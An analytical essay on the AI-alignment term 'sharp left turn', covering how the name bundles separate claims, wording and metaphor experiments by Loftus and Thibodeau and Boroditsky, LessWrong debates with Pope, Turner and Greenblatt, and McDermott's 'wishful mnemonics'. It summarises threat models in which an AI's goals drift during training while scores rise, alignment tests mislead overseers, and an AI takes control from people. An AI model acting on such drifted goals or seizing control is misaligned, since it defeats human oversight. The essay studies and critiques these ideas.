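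The two pictures suggest different precautions. A passenger who worries that the driver might swerve will watch the steering and sit near the brake, while one who worries about taking the wrong bus will check where it's going before she gets on, because she won't be able to tell from the first ten stops.

The phrase also doesn't suggest that the system has become far more capable, since a car that turns left is no more powerful than before. Someone hearing "sharp left turn" for the first time might guess that something had suddenly gone wrong, but probably wouldn't guess that an AI had mastered physics and bioengineering. The phrase therefore leaves out the reach claim, the only one that all five definitions include, and strongly suggests the suddenness claim, which several of them omit or make optional.

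Soares also uses images other than the turn. In June, he explains the turn as a system "sliding into the capabilities well". In July, he writes of slopes that an intelligence can "snowball down", gaining a great deal of skill but no alignment. A snowball grows all the way down the hill, with no clear moment when it becomes large. If Soares had named his forecast after the snowball, people might have argued less about whether it would happen suddenly.

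### Experiments on wording

That last suggestion depends on whether small choices of wording affect what people think, which psychologists have tested on other topics. *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report* (Loftus, 1975) describes an experiment by Loftus and Zanni on the difference between "the" and "a". They showed 100 students a short film of a car accident and then gave them 22 questions. Of the six that mattered, three were about things in the film and three were about things that weren't. Half the students read questions such as "Did you see the broken headlight?", while the other half read the same questions with "a" in place of "the". Students who read "the" were more likely to say they had seen the thing, whether or not it was in the film.

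Her later experiments tested whether the effect lasts. In one, 150 students watched a video of an accident, in which no barn appeared. She asked half of them how fast a white sports car was going "when it passed the barn" on a country road, and asked the other half the same question without mentioning a barn. A week later, 13 of the 75 students in the first group (17.3%) said they had seen a barn, compared with 2 of the 75 in the second (2.7%).

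The word "barn" might have had this effect by itself, so Loftus ran another experiment to separate mentioning a thing from presupposing it. Another 150 students watched a film shot from inside a car that hits a baby carriage. One group answered questions that presupposed things missing from the film, such as "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?" A second group got direct questions, such as "Did you see a school bus in the film?" A control group got neither. All three then answered the direct questions a week later:

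| Earlier questions | Said they had seen the missing things |
|---|---|
| Presupposed them | 29.2% |
| Asked about them directly | 15.6% |
| Didn't mention them | 8.4% |

Questions that took the missing things for granted raised false reports by 20.8 percentage points over the control group, while questions that only asked about them raised false reports by 7.2 points, about a third as much. If forecasts worked the same way, even the question "Will there be a sharp left turn?" might make some people more likely to expect one.

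There are good reasons to doubt that forecasts work the same way. The students were trying to remember something they had seen once, but a forecast describes an event that hasn't happened, so nobody can misremember it. Loftus also hid her presuppositions among 40 other questions, whereas writers often put "the sharp left turn" in a heading. A suspicious reader can also go back and check the argument. Even under conditions that favoured the effect, more than four out of five students in the sports car experiment didn't report a barn.

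The evidence on metaphors is less consistent. In *Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011), people read a short report on rising crime in a fictional city. The crime figures were the same for everyone, but half the people read that crime was "a wild beast preying on" the city, and the other half read that it was "a virus infecting" it. In the first experiment, with 485 students, those who read about a beast were more inclined to suggest catching and jailing criminals, and those who read about a virus were more inclined to suggest dealing with causes such as poverty. When asked which part of the report had influenced them most, people generally pointed to the figures, not the metaphor.

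In a second experiment, changing one word of the report was enough to change people's suggestions. In the third, people gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report with neither metaphor, and this did not affect their suggestions. In the last two, people said which issue they would investigate, such as schools or the police. The metaphor affected their choices when it came in the first sentence but not in the last. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by shaping how people understand what they read next. If they are right, "sharp left turn" would have the most effect on people who see the name before the argument, as readers of Soares's post do in its title.

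In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky then reported similar results when people chose from a list of policies. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) followed up with four experiments in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* and found no effect of the metaphor. They added a neutral version of the report, in which crime was "a problem", and versions without other words that might support the metaphor, such as "succumbed". In the first two experiments, they also asked people for their preferences before reading. Reading about crime made people favour stricter enforcement whichever version they got.

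Steen and colleagues considered whether they had missed a small effect. They calculated that their first three experiments had chances of 27%, 28% and 28% of detecting one. If a small effect was real, the chance that all three would miss it was therefore 38% (0.73 × 0.72 × 0.72). An 80% chance of detecting it required at least 967 people, so they made the fourth experiment large enough. The chance that all four would miss it was then no more than about 8% (0.38 × 0.2).

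This makes even a small effect fairly unlikely in the conditions they tested. But *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015) reported that public opinion on crime had shifted, and that the metaphors still influenced people when the analysis accounted for this shift. A metaphor for crime may therefore slightly affect people's reasoning in some conditions, but the effect can't be relied on.

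None of these experiments tested the phrase "sharp left turn" or the people who use it. Researchers could do so fairly cheaply by giving newcomers one of three versions of the same paragraph, with "the sharp left turn", "a possible sharp left turn" or a plain description of the claims, and asking them how likely each claim is. The plain description would be the neutral version that Thibodeau and Boroditsky's first experiments lacked.

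### Three sentences rewritten

Writers don't have to wait for that experiment to state their claims openly. The sequel's opening, with its turn "that comes" and its "fact that" alignment lags, could have read:

> In my last post, I predicted that an AI's capabilities will at some point spread to many fields far from its training, and that this will happen quickly. I also predicted that its alignment will fail when they spread.

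A reader can now deny one claim without denying the others. Pope could accept that capabilities will spread but object to "quickly", and Millidge could dispute the last sentence directly.

Soares could have put his question about truthfulness to the imaginary Cotton-Barratt like this:

> I expect an AI's capabilities to spread quickly to many new fields, and I expect this to undo its training in truthfulness. If its capabilities do spread, what would keep the AI truthful?

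Cotton-Barratt could answer the question, or he could say that he doesn't expect truthfulness to come undone and ask why Soares does.

The June post's footnote says that "Pre-left-turn AIs will get better at various 'alignment' metrics", in ways that Soares expects to create a false sense of security. A rewritten version has to spell out the no-warning claim:

> AIs will get better at tests of alignment. Later, I expect their capabilities to spread quickly to many new fields and their alignment to fail. I don't think good results on the earlier tests are much evidence against this.

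Spelling out the claims lengthens the question about truthfulness from 13 words to 33, and a writer who assesses a dozen plans would have to repeat most of those words for each one. Readers would start to skip the repeated part, and might then miss a plan for which one of the claims was different.

A shorter fix is "How would you keep it in there if there were a sharp left turn?", which is only one word longer than the original. It no longer takes the turn for granted. But it still joins the claims together, so someone who doubts only the suddenness claim can't tell whether the question applies to the gradual change they expect. It also sounds less sure than Soares is, and someone with good reason to expect a danger shouldn't present it as merely hypothetical. The longer version can express more confidence by changing "I expect" to "I'm almost certain".

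The longer wording also forces a writer to make decisions that the phrase lets him put off. For example, each rewritten sentence uses "quickly" for "sharp", but Soares might reply that he meant a break with past trends. He would then have to choose one meaning, which a critic might find easier to attack. This is a disadvantage for the writer, but it helps everyone trying to find out whether he's right.

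Perhaps the most practical compromise is for a writer to state the claims in full once, say how confident they are in each, and use the short name after that. Readers who start at the beginning will know what the name stands for. But people often quote a paragraph from the middle of a post, and the quotation will contain the name without the claims.

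## What happened to the claims once the phrase was in use

Some people who wrote about the sharp left turn after June 2022 treated it as settled, including one of its best-known critics. This fits the idea that readers tend to accept the claims along with the name. But other readers disputed the claims in the comments under Soares's first post, and people were still disputing them in 2025.

### Judging research plans by the turn

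Soares soon began to treat the turn as settled. Near the end of the June post, he wrote that the field's approaches "nearly all assume this problem away, or direct their attention elsewhere." Four weeks later, he reviewed other researchers' plans to explain why he considered the problem neglected. He found a few promising, but he judged them largely by what they would do about the turn.

Soares judges both that researchers' plans would fail in a sharp left turn and that the researchers are neglecting the hard part of alignment. Only the second judgment depends on a turn being fairly likely. Similarly, an engineer can ask whether a bridge would survive an earthquake without predicting one, but she needs evidence that the town gets earthquakes before she reports that its bridge builders are all neglecting the hardest part of their job. A researcher who doubts the turn can agree that her plan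 would fail in one and still carry on with it, but she can't agree that she is missing the hard part of alignment. When Soares remarks that disbelief is a sure way to avoid the problem, he doesn't distinguish her from someone who has never thought about the turn.

In an exchange on LessWrong, one alignment researcher said he didn't yet see the sharp left turn as a bottleneck. He would probably have agreed with Soares if people had examined many plausible approaches, concluded that they would fail, and then named what the failures had in common. Soares did examine many plans, but he already had the name and used it to look for the failures.

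Another commenter noticed that the two sides had similar complaints. The researcher wanted Soares and Yudkowsky to describe concrete problems, and they wanted other researchers to describe concrete solutions.

### Critics who use the name

In his essay *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope writes of "evolution's sharp left turn" as a fact. The title alone doesn't assume that there was a turn, because a person can say there is no evidence for something without believing in it.

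Pope accepts that human capabilities rose abruptly and attributes the rise to culture. But Soares's term also covers a failure of alignment, and Pope denies that human history contains the kind of failure Soares predicts for AI. By using the term, Pope seems to concede more than he believes. A reader who skims the debate might conclude that both sides agree one sharp left turn has happened and disagree only about whether another will.

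A commenter under Soares's first post used the name even more freely. They guessed that humanity took a sharp left turn when it developed a general enough language, another when it developed writing, and possibly a third when most people learned to read. They reasoned that language let many brains work on the same problem and that writing gave people a memory outside their heads.

This is a sensible account of human progress, but it leaves out the lag claim. The spread of literacy, for example, didn't cause anyone's alignment to fail. A person who uses the name this way can believe in sharp left turns without expecting any danger from them, so the name can spread without some of its original claims.

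### Objections from the first comments onward

Soares's post drew 55 comments on LessWrong, and several of them attacked its premises. One commenter also expected a discontinuity in intelligence but thought the post argued for it poorly. The commenter said natural selection wasn't an attempt to align anything, so its poor results at alignment are no surprise. People likewise spend far more on capabilities than on alignment, and the commenter asked whether alignment would still lag so far behind if they reversed the ratio.

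A defender of the post replied that natural selection didn't try to make humans good at chess or nuclear physics either, yet they are. He argued that if a short-sighted process selects both for wanting a goal and for skill at pursuing it, and the skill generalises much better, then the two probably differ in some important way. The commenter accepted this as a strong version of the argument, but thought it showed only that alignment doesn't come by default, which is a weaker claim than that alignment is hard or that current approaches won't work. The defender agreed that reversing the ratio would greatly improve the odds.

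Other commenters questioned Soares's claim that skill has an attractor and alignment doesn't. One suggested that cooperation might be an attractor too, because an AI trained among other agents has to learn the difference between serving everyone's preferences, whatever they are, and serving one party's at the others' expense. The reply was that "best for all" sounds simple only because the words are short. An AI could have any of an enormous range of goals, such as becoming as confident as possible that 673 is prime, and few of them involve anybody's welfare.

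This reply shows that caring about everyone is a small target, but the commenter had argued that training among other agents might pull an AI towards it. Another commenter proposed creating such a pull deliberately, by training an AI on many cases in which a system becomes much smarter and has to stay aligned, but admitted that these cases would be hard to make. A third doubted that the well of good reasoning exists, because continued failure to find it gives people more reason to question it.

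Longer responses followed. Krakovna and colleagues published their breakdown of the claims on 12 August 2022. One of them later wrote that the work had helped her understand the forecast "better (or at all)". Pope's rebuttal came out in 2023 and won a prize.

In 2025 the Alignment Forum's tag page, *Sharp Left Turn*, listed twelve posts, including the two-part breakdown, Pope's rebuttal and a reply to it, and Byrnes's review. Readers scored Byrnes's review highest, at 86 points, followed by Soares's original post at 74 and Pope's rebuttal at 67. This suggests that the community gave the forecast's critics plenty of attention.

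The list probably makes the debate look more thorough than it was, though, because people tag posts that are about the turn and are unlikely to tag one in which a researcher dismisses a colleague's plan with a sentence about it. Even some tagged titles assume the turn will happen, such as Jermyn's *It matters when the first sharp left turn happens*.

Even so, the name probably helped critics. While the idea was only an item in Yudkowsky's list, a critic would have had to explain which part of the list they meant. After Soares named it, Pope could use the name in the title of his critique.

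### McDermott's warning

People in AI have complained about misleading names for half a century. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) criticised researchers who gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, describes these "wishful mnemonics" as one of three mistakes the paper concentrates on.

Such a name does no harm in ordinary programming. Everybody knows what sorting is and can check whether a routine called "SORT" does it. But nobody knew how to write a program that understands, so a researcher who called his main loop "UNDERSTAND" was, in McDermott's words, "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question". McDermott thought the researcher would mislead himself most of all.

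McDermott suggested calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether the researcher could convince anyone that G0034 implements some part of understanding. Another option was to name the loop after what it does, for example "NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER". If the researcher's theory is that understanding consists of finding intersections in networks, this name at least lets people see the theory and dispute it.

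The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later borrowed McDermott's phrase. According to *Wishful mnemonics* (2023), the lure of such names is the third fallacy she describes in "Why AI is Harder Than We Think".

McDermott's warning only partly fits the sharp left turn. The researchers he criticized had a program that anybody could run to find out how little it understood, which isn't possible with a sharp left turn. The names in his examples also made programs sound more impressive than they were, while Soares's term is meant to alarm. But in both cases, people can accept a conclusion because of the name, when the work was supposed to establish it.

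McDermott's remedy works rather well here. If Soares had asked how a plan would keep an AI truthful after G0034, the researcher would have had to ask what G0034 was and why Soares expected it. The title of Soares's post also contains McDermott's other kind of name, "capabilities generalization", which describes what is supposed to happen. It is duller than "the sharp left turn", which may be why fewer people use it for the forecast.

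### Turner's complaint and the replies

Alex Turner's *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024) applies McDermott's warning to the alignment community. Turner lists many terms that he thinks distort people's reasoning, including "agents", "power-seeking" and "optimization pressure", but he doesn't list "sharp left turn".

One of Turner's main examples is "reward", which in reinforcement learning is a number that the training process uses to adjust a system. A system can change in response to this number without caring about it, but the word "reward" suggests that the system wants it. Turner prefers "reinforcement", which he considers imperfect but better. He estimates that he lost about 3,000 hours to such "word games".

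Turner also says that "a lot of the case for AI accident risk" comes down to word games. Ryan Greenblatt replied that people in the field broadly agree that the terms are suggestive, but that this is little evidence for Turner's much stronger claim. Turner answered that he hadn't meant the essay to support that claim and had only mentioned it as another of his beliefs.

Greenblatt and Turner then discussed, as an example, Ajeya Cotra's scenario in which training leads an AI to take control from people. Greenblatt said that a reader could replace "reward" with "thing that resulted in reinforcement" and the argument would still hold. Turner thought that without the word "reward" it would be harder to justify singling out particular long-term goals the AI might pursue. The disagreement is useful because anyone can make the substitution and check whether the argument loses a step.

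A commenter objected that Turner was criticising vocabulary when he should have been criticising arguments. The commenter said he uses "expectation" to mean a probability-weighted average, not something an AI feels, and doesn't want to prove this every time. If a word has led somebody to a wrong conclusion, he argued, a critic should be able to spell out what the word means and show the mistake. Turner answered that he had done roughly this. He had noticed people's words, talked to them, and found errors of reasoning that matched the words.

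Another commenter recommended asking for an example whenever someone uses a vague term, then following the argument through the example. Long definitions are harder to keep in mind than examples, and people often define a term badly even when they use it consistently. For the sharp left turn, the obvious example is Soares's story about OpenMind, but the argument always works there because he wrote the story.

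### Whether names mislead experienced researchers

Turner's list doesn't include the sharp left turn, but a commenter on his essay brought it up. The commenter agreed that many discussions of AI risk are confused and blamed MIRI for part of the confusion, saying that the concept "seems to be primarily communicated via metaphor and cryptic sayings". The commenter suspected that the people at MIRI had much better models than they had managed to convey.

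The same commenter didn't think senior researchers were very confused. Most of the muddled conversations they remembered had involved very junior people, such as fellows of MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers. They blamed recruitment, saying that junior people, often in student groups, do much of the work of attracting even more junior people, and rely on analogies and suggestive terms because they have little time to make their case. Greenblatt likewise thinks the terms do less harm once a person has done enough technical work to see what they refer to.

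Another reply was that a field's success depends much more on its best researchers than on its average ones, so a few good researchers can make progress even if many others misuse a term. McDermott had conceded something similar in 1976, when he wrote that most AI workers were responsible people who knew the pitfalls of their field.

The reaction to Soares's phrase gives these replies some support, since experienced researchers divided it into claims, rebutted it or asked for evidence. But the replies rest on people's impressions of conversations, and a researcher who shares an assumption with her colleagues will find it hard to notice. The commenter who defended senior researchers guessed that Turner would disagree.

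Even if senior researchers aren't misled, newcomers may be. A student might assume that the sharp left turn is settled science, and a few years later she may be choosing which research to fund.

### The mechanism that readers miss

*Sharp Left Turn*, the admiring review of Soares's post, makes the opposite complaint, that readers "completely missed" the specific dynamics he had in mind. It was written for LessWrong's annual review of old posts, probably by Mikhail Samin, who works on AI governance and on improving people's understanding of AI risk.

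The review describes what might happen inside a neural network during reinforcement learning. The network starts with a loose collection of rules of thumb that together roughly pursue some goals. Training strengthens whatever raises the score, and the parts that are better at achieving long-term goals tend to raise it more, so the network gradually comes to work more like them. It might also switch fairly abruptly from the rules of thumb to one coherent planner.

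Either way, training favours a more capable planner, whether or not it has the old goals. The planner stores its goals differently from the loose collection and may score better even if those goals are different, so the network's goals could change while its score keeps rising.

A village shop can work the same way. Suppose a family runs it together, somewhat chaotically, and lets pensioners pay at the end of the month. An absent owner looks only at the weekly takings and gives more authority to whoever increases them. After a year, one efficient nephew makes all the decisions. The takings have risen steadily, but they don't show whether he still gives the pensioners credit, and the owner never chose him for that.

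This mechanism is more informative than the slogan that capabilities generalise further than alignment, and it changes what counts as evidence. To test it, researchers would have to follow a network through training and check whether its goals change as it becomes a more coherent planner. They couldn't refute it by showing that a chatbot stays polite on unfamiliar questions, or support it by showing that a user can trick the chatbot into rudeness.

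The reviewer reports no such test and admits to not having worked on the problem or understanding it well. Parts of the account are also guesses about how networks develop. The shop's owner could have prevented the trouble by asking the pensioners, and AI developers can reward more than one thing too.

Readers' trouble with the mechanism fits the complaint about cryptic sayings, since a vivid name helps people remember a prediction but not the reasons for it.

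### Ten uses of the phrase

Eight web searches made for other purposes turned up the ten uses below. The searches didn't cover research papers or news, and none of the uses is definitely from 2026. Byrnes wrote all four of the uses known to be from 2025, including *Foom & Doom 2*, an essay on why he expects technical alignment to be hard. The ten uses therefore show some of the ways people use the phrase, but not how common each one is.

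In the table, "argued" means the writer discusses reasons for or against the forecast, and "assumed" means the writer takes a sharp left turn for granted. "Conditional" means the writer leaves open whether one will happen, and "mentioned" means the writer only repeats the term.

| Use | What the writer does | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's review, 2025 | Gives reasons for reassurance and for concern | Argued |
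| Byrnes's paraphrase of a commenter, 2025 | Infers from the lack of a turn so far that none will come | Argued |
| Byrnes's reply under the same review, 2025 | Says that constant realignment would "eliminate sharp-left-turn-type problems" | Assumed |
| *Foom & Doom 2*, 2025 | Notes that people sometimes use the phrase for problems he expects | Mentioned |
| Post about early public warnings of misalignment | Adds "AKA a sharp left turn" in brackets | Mentioned |
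| Comment about human evolution | Calls both halves of Soares's argument handwavy and wrong | Argued |
| Comment about new alignment problems | Refers readers to Soares's post and the discussion after it | Mentioned |
| Later comment on the breakdown of the claims | Compares them with a more widely shared account of AI risk | Argued |
| Reply to Soares's sequel, 2022 | Asks what would count as a turn, "and will there be one?" | Conditional |
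| Comment listing questions about AI risk | Asks whether slow, continuous progress would remove the worry | Conditional |

Some of these classifications are debatable. In a reply under his review, Byrnes says the problems would be eliminated if AIs always thought like their supervisors and never became more powerful than them, an assumption he calls dubious. Despite the "if", this suggests that the problems would otherwise arise. He had argued for that at length in the review, but the reply alone presents the problems as a given.

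Even if these ten uses had been drawn at random, finding one that assumed the turn would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. A proper count would need a random sample of a few hundred uses from papers, news reports and forums. At least two people would have to classify them independently, reading enough of each text to see whether the writer had argued for the turn earlier.
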